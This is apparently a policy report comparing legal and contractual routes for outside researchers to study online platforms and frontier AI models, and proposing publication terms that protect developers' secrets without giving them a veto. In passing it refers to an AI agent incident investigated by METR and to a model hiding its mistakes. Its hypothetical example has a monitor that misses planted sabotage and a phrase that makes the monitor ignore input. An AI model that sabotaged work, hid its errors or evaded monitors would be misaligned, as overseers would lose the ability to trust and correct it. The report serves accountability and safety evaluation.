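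Sometime after February 2026, Matheson wrote that the Irish regulator had not yet issued any reasoned requests. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch announced in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* that it was making one of the first applications, for data on whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites. By September, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) described AlgorithmWatch as already using vetted access for that investigation. The regulator may have approved the application by then, or Vermeulen and Lemoine may have been referring loosely to a pending one.

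The most important parts of the system are largely untested. None of these accounts describes a dispute over an NDA, a failed mediation or a platform that tried to stop a paper. A regulator's first few decisions on such disputes will probably shape many later ones.

If a platform ignores a reasoned request, the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Digital Services Act (DSA) (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Irish law also requires a platform to give access once the regulator has issued a request (Law Reform Commission, *Broadcasting Act 2009*, 2009, section 187). But Peers notes that courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaching the DSA. Researchers who receive incomplete data from a platform may therefore have to wait for an authority to act.

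### Public data and direct dealings with platforms

Article 40(12) sets out a separate route for data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company, and the regulator cannot make the request for them. Applicants don't need to belong to a research organisation, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and show that they need it to study a systemic risk. The conditions that the Irish regulator lists for this route do not include a commitment to publish.

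Here the company keeps much more of its leverage, even though the law gives researchers a right to the data. The company designs the application form, decides whether a researcher qualifies and runs the interface that supplies the data. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* reports that in the first year researchers faced inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data.

Of the 27 respondents to the Irish survey who had used a platform's own access programme, only 2 had received all the data they asked for, while 16 had received some and 9 had received none. The sample is small, and some of these programmes may have been unrelated to the DSA, but the result is what one would expect if the company that holds the data also judges the applications.

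In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Enforcement can therefore work, but the fine came more than two years after the duty to share that data began to apply, and was little help to a researcher who had needed posts from a 2024 election.

The two routes show that a right of access is much weaker if the company administers it. A law that required AI developers to admit "qualified researchers" but let each developer decide who qualified would resemble paragraph 12. The EU's Code of Practice is already fairly close to that, because it lets developers choose outside evaluators using their own published criteria.

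### ChatGPT under the DSA

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT, OpenAI's main product, as a very large online search engine under the DSA, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vetted researchers will then be able to request ChatGPT data under Article 40.

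It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. The designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function, and most conversations may not involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They also argue that the design of the underlying model, from its training data to how it ranks its answers, affects what users of the search function see. OpenAI could reply that the Commission designated a search engine and not a language model.

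A study of how ChatGPT chooses news sources would be well within the scope of Article 40. Researchers could ask for logs of which sites it cited and the results of any OpenAI tests comparing two ways of ranking them. The team would need written approval before publishing if it worked under OpenAI's research publications clause. Article 40 would instead require it to publish, and OpenAI's main chance to protect its secrets would come before the team saw the data.

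Access to the model's weights would be harder to get. The Irish regulator advises that researchers may request any type of data that meets the conditions, so a request for weights isn't obviously impossible. But the researchers would have to show that they couldn't do the research with less, and OpenAI could cite both concerns in Article 40's second ground, security and trade secrets. A regulator would probably offer them something narrower, such as running set tests on a particular version. The DSA gives researchers a way to study what ChatGPT does to its users. Although public security is among the risks it covers, it was not designed for finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

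### How the AI rules compare

Article 92 of the AI Act is stronger than Article 40 in that it covers the model itself, but it does not require the Commission's experts to publish. Article 78 requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The developer cannot veto the experts' conclusions, but the Commission decides what to release, so the public may never read them.

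The Code of Practice brings in evaluators from outside government but leaves more decisions to the developer. It requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues explain that access may be appropriate because it follows best practice, matches the state of the art, or uses a more innovative process, and they suggest that these currently correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. A developer could offer black-box access and call it best practice, while the evaluators argued that they needed to examine the model's internals because of its new abilities. Under the DSA a regulator would settle that question before the work began, whereas under the Code the developer decides first and the evaluators have little to bargain with.

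Under the Illinois act and the proposed federal act, hired auditors or verifiers write reports that the developer redacts and publishes. The US government's testers depend on developers' cooperation much as METR does.

The table sets these arrangements beside the DSA. "Block" covers any power to stop, delay or cut findings.

| Arrangement | Who selects the outsiders | Who sets the terms | Who may block findings | Who must publish | Who hears disputes |
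|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, non-public data | Regulator | Regulator, after suggestions from both sides | No power given to the platform | Researchers | Regulator, then courts; mediation is optional |
| DSA, public data | Platform checks legal conditions | Platform, within the law | No power given to the platform, but it can stall access | No stated duty | Commission can investigate and fine |
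| AI Act evaluation | Commission | Commission | Commission controls release | No stated duty on experts | EU courts |
| EU Code, after release | Developer, by published criteria | Developer, within the Code | Developer can delay for 30 business days, or longer if "exceptionally necessary" | No stated duty | Nobody named for disputed delays |
| Illinois audit | Developer hires the auditor | Contract, within the act | Developer can redact on listed grounds | Developer | Nobody named for redactions |
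| Proposed federal verification | Developer hires a licensed verifier | Contract, within the bill | Developer can redact on listed grounds | Developer | Commerce official reviews redactions |
| Voluntary programmes | Developer | Developer, sometimes after negotiation | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Usually only the courts, under the contract |

Only the first arrangement both has a regulator select the researchers and requires those researchers to publish. Unlike the AI Act, the American texts guarantee a public document, but they require the developer to publish it, which also gives the developer the first chance to edit it.

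The arrangements also define independence differently. An American auditor can take the developer's money as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. A vetted researcher under the DSA must be independent of commercial interests, and the Irish regulator warns that disclosing a conflict is not enough, so a paid auditor would presumably not qualify. Even METR, which takes no funding from AI companies, might have to explain its free credits.

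A legislature could combine these features. It could keep hired auditors for routine checks on whether developers follow their own rules, because those checks need regular staff and funding. It could give independent researchers a separate right to investigate what the auditors were not asked about. Auditors and researchers would also check each other's work, so a developer could no longer rely on a favourable audit that nobody else could test.

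### What would transfer to model weights

The DSA lets regulators approve direct file transfers for some data, but this would rarely be sensible for the weights of a frontier model. A leak of platform records violates the privacy of the people in them, while a leak of model weights could endanger people who had nothing to do with the research. Most researchers wouldn't need a copy of the weights anyway.

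The DSA's alternative transfers much better. A regulator can require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, which is a controlled computer system where they can analyse data without taking it away. Its operator must:

- limit the risk that anyone copies, changes or removes the data without permission;
- give each researcher an individual identity and access only to the approved data;
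- keep logs of who did what;
- provide enough computing power for the project;
- monitor whether all of this is working.

Each of these would suit model access. Charnock and colleagues add protections from other industries, such as accounts that deactivate automatically, rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them, and escorts for anyone on site.

The computing requirement would be much harder to meet for model access. Analysing a platform's records might need one good server, while running and retraining a frontier model needs expensive hardware that the developer may be best placed to supply. The Delegated Regulation requires enough computing power for the project but doesn't specify who pays for it. If a law on model access left that open, a developer could grant all the access the law required but provide too little computing time for researchers to use it.

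It also matters who runs the environment, which under the DSA can be either the platform or a third party. A developer that ran it and kept detailed logs could see which tests the researchers ran, and could often work out the results before anyone had written a draft. If it also checked every file that researchers took out, to make sure none contained weights, it could delay a paper by being slow to clear a chart. These checks are necessary, but in the developer's hands they would recreate prepublication review without anyone having agreed to it. The case for a third-party operator is therefore stronger for weights than for most platform data.

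The rules on objections would need little change. A developer that wanted to change the means of access would have to show a specific danger and propose an alternative. This requirement would have helped in the Hugging Face investigation, when METR had to accept OpenAI's claim that the main model was no longer available. A regulator applying the DSA's test would have asked whether OpenAI had substantiated the claim and whether the loss of access was permanent.

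The duty to supply changelogs would also work well for AI models. A changelog should record changes like the emergency adjustments Meta made to Facebook's feed during the 2020 election study. AI developers often adjust models and safeguards, so an evaluator needs to know whether the system changed during testing.

Extending a legal right of access to unreleased models would take more work. Researchers cannot request access to a model they don't know exists, and a developer would have good reason to keep an unreleased model out of a public catalogue. The developer could instead give the regulator a confidential list of its models, and the regulator could match approved teams to them. The teams would then depend on the regulator to identify which models deserved study.

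Vetting would also have to be faster and looser. Under the DSA, regulators approve researchers for one project at a time. The researchers cannot reuse the data for another project, and adding a team member requires a new application. This makes sense for personal data, because people's records shouldn't pass freely between studies. But evaluators of AI models often learn most by following up something unexpected. If a team testing a model's hacking skills noticed the model hiding its mistakes, the team should not have to wait another 80 working days to find out why. A regulator could vet teams and their security in advance, approve broad areas of research, and decide separately on access to each new model.

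Security checks would have to be stricter than under the DSA. Research organisations anywhere in the world can apply for platform data, and van de Kerkhof worries that the rules offer few safeguards if a government has influence over a university. That concern is greater for a frontier model, which a government might want for its own use. Stricter checks would exclude some capable researchers, and developers would probably lobby for checks strict enough to exclude most of them. The regulator should therefore set the standard itself and apply it equally to a developer's critics and supporters.

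The DSA has no procedure for handling a hazardous finding. The regulator considers the risks before access begins, and after that the researchers publish. This is tolerable for a study of political advertising, where the worst disclosures would usually involve personal data or trade secrets, which the access conditions already cover. But a team with deep access to a frontier model might discover an unforeseen hazard, such as a reliable way to make the model design a toxin. The access conditions wouldn't tell the team what to withhold, and its duty to publish would favour disclosure. A mandate for model access would need someone other than the developer to decide, after such a finding, whether it should be published.

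## Agreement terms that could protect secrets without a veto

Even if a neutral party ruled on hazardous findings, developers would still need to protect trade secrets, correct errors and fix security flaws before a paper appears. An access agreement can give the developer a limited power for each purpose and leave the decision to publish with the researchers. Eight terms could achieve most of this. Developers, evaluators and lawmakers have tried or proposed most of them, usually one or two at a time.

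### A closed list of grounds, with written reasons

A closed list of grounds for redaction is meant to stop a developer from cutting a passage because it is embarrassing. The pending federal bill has such a list for its verifiers, and Meta accepted a list limited to confidential and personal information for the 2020 election study.

A list of permitted grounds for redaction can become useless if one of them is too broad. When METR's team moved into Anthropic's offices in October 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company could not veto the team's conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) added that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both accounts are fair, but they understate the company's power. METR disclosed that, in the assessment that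 followed, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so this ground lets the company redact almost all of it.

A better list would name kinds of facts. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information. An agreement could list "the amount of computing power used in a training run", because a critic and a supporter of the developer could agree on whether a sentence contains it. "Commercially sensitive information" is too broad an entry because it could also cover a bad safety result, which hurts the developer's sales.

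The agreement should also limit the size of each cut. If a draft gives the computation used to train a model as 3.1 × 10^26 operations, the developer could ask the team to write "more than 10^26" instead. Readers would still learn that the model is above the threshold in the Illinois act.

If the developer must give written reasons, it has to connect each cut to an entry on the list, and anyone hearing an appeal has something to rule on. But the reasons can be too short to help. In METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, one AI agent appears as "PHASEONE[big]" because part of the name it chose for itself was cut, and the only reason given is "IP", for intellectual property. The missing part may have revealed something about OpenAI's systems, but readers can't tell.

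A useful reason for a cut would explain what a competitor or an attacker could do with the detail. That explanation might give the secret away, so the developer could send the full version to the researchers and the decider, and write a one-line version for publication. If the developer justifies every cut with the same sentence, the decider should be able to reject the cuts on that basis alone.

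### A deadline for comments

Setting a deadline on the developer's right to comment prevents stalling, because the researchers may publish once it passes, even without a reply. The EU Code caps most delays at 30 business days, and Facebook's data contract gave the company at least 30 days. METR gave four companies a week's notice of its *Frontier Risk Report*.

A developer can still delay publication under a deadline by holding all its objections until the last day, or by treating each revised draft as a new paper that restarts the clock. The agreement should therefore set a single review period that begins with the first complete draft, and should treat silence as no objection. Any exception for special cases, like the one in the EU Code, should require approval from a named person outside the company.

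Comments can also change a paper's tone, as OpenAI's did with the Hugging Face report. Forbidding such changes would be a mistake, since some complaints about tone are justified. The researchers could instead publish the comments they acted on, so that readers can judge the changes. Developers might write more guarded comments as a result, but the benefit to readers seems to outweigh this.

Developers usually get advance notice of researchers' papers without giving any in return. OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face attack drew partly on METR's investigation, but METR did not see it before publication. An agreement could require the developer to show researchers any public statement about their work as far in advance as they show the developer their paper. That would make it harder for a company to spend a month preparing a rebuttal and release it before the researchers can answer.

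### Appeal to a neutral decider

Someone has to interpret the list of grounds when the two sides disagree. *Frontier AI Auditing* would use an arbitrator or a standard-setting body, and the DSA gives the equivalent decisions to a regulator. The agreement must also settle what happens to the paper during a dispute. The safest rule is to leave out the disputed detail until the ruling and publish the rest. Otherwise a developer could appeal against everything just to delay publication.

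There could be too many disputes to settle quickly. METR's private report on the Hugging Face attack quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed it to publish 30 of them. If METR had been able to appeal and had done so for each of the others, a decider with ten days would have had to rule on at least seven a day.

The decider could instead rule on whether an agent's raw reasoning is a trade secret at all. OpenAI might argue that many excerpts together reveal more than a few do. That is a reasonable argument for some limit, but the company would have to explain why 30 excerpts were safe and 60 weren't.

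Appeals also cost money, and a university group can't match a developer's legal budget. The DSA makes the platform pay for mediation. A similar rule for AI should send the developer's payment through the regulator, so that whoever decides the appeal doesn't depend on the developer for future cases.

### Marked redactions and a statement of their importance

Marking each cut prevents readers from mistaking an incomplete report for a complete one. METR's redaction summary statements are the most developed version of this practice in use. Under METR's approach to transparency, published on 14 October 2026, a developer can hide evidence but not the fact that it did so. This is a substantial concession for a voluntary arrangement, and a mandate should offer researchers at least as much.

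The parties can end up negotiating how to describe a cut. In the Hugging Face report, METR and OpenAI worked out wording for the redactions that both could accept. The statement at the top covers only important cuts whose description they could not agree on. A developer could use such negotiations to get a mild description of a serious gap.

A fixed form for noting cuts would leave less to negotiate. Beside each cut, the researchers could state which ground the developer cited, roughly how much text is missing, which conclusion the missing text supported and whether they objected. If even the type of information removed is secret, the decider could approve a vaguer entry.

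This term also depends on the evaluator's judgment of what is important. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Two competent evaluators could therefore read the same redacted evidence and disagree about how much it matters.

When an evaluator reports that its findings depended heavily on missing evidence, a second approved team could read the full version and publish its own statement. This would expose the developer's secrets to more people, so it makes sense only for reports with serious gaps.

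### A public register of studies begun

A register would reveal studies that start but never lead to a paper. It would also prevent companies from dropping out unnoticed, which METR allowed in its *Frontier Risk Report*, because readers could compare the companies that started with those in the published report. The DSA's overviews of approved requests come close to such a register, as do the announcements some evaluators make before they begin.

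But for unreleased models, a public entry on the first day would disclose information that evaluators now work hard to keep secret. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. The most restricted level, which only the researchers directly involved may see, includes its evaluation timelines for non-public models and the identity of the developer it is working with.

A sealed entry would solve most of this. The researchers would register the study with the regulator on the first day, and the regulator would publish the entry when the developer released the model or after six months, whichever came first. If a study began on 1 March and the developer released the model on 1 May, the public would learn in May that the work had started in March. If the developer had not released the model by 1 September, the regulator would publish the entry that day.

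Vague entries would defeat the purpose, because "safety properties of an advanced system" fits almost any paper. An entry should state the question and the main planned measurement, or state that the team is looking for unexpected behaviour and has no fixed measurement. Developers might also avoid registering the early part of a study by calling it a preliminary conversation, so the duty to register could begin when researchers first receive anything non-public.

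### A ban on retaliation through later access

The EU Code forbids developers to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow its conditions, but retaliation is hard to prove because a developer can usually punish an evaluator without saying so. It can stop offering free credits, take three weeks to answer each question, or say that its engineers are too busy to help. Few university groups could replace the free credits that METR used in the Hugging Face investigation.

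A ban on retaliation should therefore cover credits, staff time and speed as well as formal access. If any of these gets worse for a laboratory within a year of its publishing a critical paper, the developer should have to give the regulator a reason supported by records. A laboratory that has lost a key to the developer's systems, for example, shouldn't be able to keep its access by complaining of retaliation.

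Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve, since a team may need the company's offices, equipment and computing power to do the work. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* lists companies' willingness to grant the necessary access among the uncertainties about METR's future as an auditor.

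A regulator could reduce this dependence by setting the amount of computing power in the access decision and handling renewals itself. No ban would stop researchers from wanting to stay on good terms with the people they work beside.

### Publication of the agreement, and evaluators' own standards

Readers can take a developer's influence into account only if they know the terms of the agreement. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research give a high-level description of the scope and terms of the Hugging Face investigation.

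The parties could publish the whole agreement except for prices and security arrangements. A summary would be less useful because it can leave out the definition of confidential information, which caused the trouble in Facebook's contract.

Researchers and developers might still make side agreements. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that reviewers would not interfere with METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. That understanding protected METR, but a private agreement to soften criticism of a company would be just as invisible to outsiders. The published agreement should therefore state that the researchers are under no other restrictions on publication.

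Standard terms would help a small team more than publication alone, since it would no longer have to win each clause for itself. Evaluators have started to write some:

- METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations.
- METR also publishes its approach to working with AI companies on projects that the public might rely on to understand risks. Alongside it is a proposal for studying three subjects: incidents inside a developer, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research.
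- In July 2026 METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents, which covers the questions to answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share the findings.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data. The classifiers could produce useful findings without exposing many secrets. For example, a team could report that 1 training episode in 5,000 contained similar misbehaviour without publishing any of the training data.

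An evaluator with published terms can tell every company that it offers the same ones, but under voluntary access a company can refuse them or find a less demanding evaluator. OpenAI's agreement on the Hugging Face attack, reached around the time of the July proposal, excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. After its four-company exercise, METR called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public. A legislature could write such standards into law as a minimum that developers can't negotiate down.

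### One finding over 45 days

A hypothetical example shows how the terms would work together. A university team with mandated access tests a developer's monitor, an AI model that watches the company's AI agents for sabotage. The team plants 80 acts of sabotage, and the monitor misses 24, or 30%.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The team sends a complete draft to the developer and a copy to the regulator |
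| 30 | 31 March | Last day for the developer to object, with a written reason for each cut |
| 40 | 10 April | Last day for the neutral decider to rule on remaining disputes |
| 45 | 15 April | Last day for the team to mark the cuts and publish |
| 75 | 15 May | The decider reviews any hold on a hazardous detail |

The developer raises five objections by 31 March:

- Four of the missed attempts took place while the monitor was offline for an update. The team checks its logs, agrees and removes those attempts. The result becomes 20 missed out of 76, or 26%.
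- The draft describes the examples used to train the monitor. Training data is on the list of grounds, so the team replaces the passage with a general sentence.
- The developer wants to replace the figure of 26% with "some attempts", because the number could encourage attackers. The team refuses.
- The draft prints a phrase that makes the monitor ignore whatever follows it. Both sides agree to leave it out for now, but the developer wants to withhold it permanently.
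- The developer dislikes the word "inadequate". This is only a comment, and the team keeps the word.

Two disputes go to the decider. The decider lets the team publish the 26% miss rate, because knowing that the monitor misses about one attempt in four doesn't tell someone how to get past it. It holds back the phrase until a review on 15 May. The paper appears on 15 April with two marked gaps and a statement that neither affects the conclusion.

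By 15 May the developer has fixed its monitor, but the same phrase still works on the monitors of two other companies. The decider extends the hold by 30 days and makes sure both companies have the phrase. The public has already known the main result for a month.

With an approval right, the developer could have blocked the whole paper because of the phrase. With a right to redact any non-public information, it could have removed the 26%, and the team could have told readers only that an important figure was missing. But with no review, the team would have published the wrong figure and a phrase that attackers could use the same day.

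### How much 45 days costs

The whole schedule takes about as long as the EU Code's standard limit, since 30 business days are 42 calendar days without holidays. A developer could release several models in that time, though the schedule may sound quick to anyone used to academic journals. If a developer released four models in seven weeks, the first at the start and the last at the end, the releases would be about 16 days apart on average. At that pace, two or three more models would appear during a 45-day review.

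Those models wouldn't all replace the one in the paper, because a developer may sell several kinds at once. Even so, the delay uses up much of the time when a finding is most useful. Suppose a developer replaces a model after 90 days, and researchers need 20 days after its release to test it and write the draft. With a 45-day review, the paper appears on day 65 and customers have 25 days to act on it. A 14-day review would give them 56 days. If the developer replaced the model after 60 days, the 45-day review would end five days after the replacement.

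Results from an older model still have some value, because a later version may have the same flaw and a weakness in how a company monitors its agents can outlast several models. If the developer announces at the end of the review that its new version fixes the problem, the agreement should let the team repeat the test on that version, or at least let it tell readers that nobody outside the company has checked the fix.

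Thirty days for objections is probably too long for most papers. METR published the Hugging Face report ten days after its last visit to OpenAI, even with time spent negotiating over its quotations. It gave four companies a week's notice after they had already approved the non-public facts in the report. An agreement could shorten the final review in a similar way, by having the developer check the background and the description of the method while the team is still testing. The developer would then need to read only the results, and a week or two might be enough. It would also have to argue for keeping most of its secrets out of the paper before it knew whether the findings were bad.

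For a serious incident, researchers could publish in two stages. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months but thinks a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The short first report would need little review if it covered only what happened and left the developer's methods for the second.

### Mistakes by deciders, rushed work and leaks

Developers will object that a neutral decider may not understand what it is ruling on. An official might not see, for example, that a harmless-looking chart reveals how a developer trained its model. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Expertise matters just as much for anyone ruling on the evaluators' drafts. The decider could still make mistakes, but written reasons help because they require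 the developer to explain the danger, and a list of specific facts leaves less to interpret.

Suppose developers ask for 100 cuts, of which 60 protect real secrets and 40 only hide embarrassing facts. If developers have the final say, all 100 cuts stand and readers wrongly lose 40 details. A decider who is right 85% of the time about both kinds would wrongly uphold 6 cuts and release 9 secrets. A more cautious decider might protect 95% of the secrets and release 70% of the embarrassing facts. Readers would then wrongly lose 12 details, and 3 secrets would get out.

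The cautious approach seems better for technical details, because a rival can't unlearn a secret. The decider should favor publishing conclusions, since readers can't protect themselves from a problem they don't know about, although some secrets would still get out.

Deadlines could also cause errors. OpenAI was still investigating the Hugging Face attack while METR was there, and its understanding kept changing. A company might make objections on day 30 that it would withdraw on day 50. The right to comment deals with most ordinary mistakes, as it did with the four bad test runs in the example. The researchers should be free to take longer than 45 days to check something, and they need access to the tested version until they publish. The decider could grant the developer one ten-day extension for a good reason. A mistake that everyone misses would need a published correction.

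The objection about leaks is the hardest to answer. Withholding disputed details until the decider rules prevents a leak in the meantime, and the developer could have a few days to ask a court to review a detail's release. If the court also wrongly allowed the release, compensation might cover some of the loss, but the developer's rivals would keep what they had learned. None of the eight terms would prevent theft, so a mandate would also need its own security rules. METR (2026) regarded its two security incidents that year as near misses and responded by spending more on security.

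The terms also fail when the secret is the evidence for a finding. A fair decider might have upheld many of the cuts Anthropic made to METR's November assessment, because details of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. Readers would have been given better reasons for each cut, but they still couldn't have checked how METR reached its estimate. A second team with the same access could at least tell them whether it reached a similar estimate.
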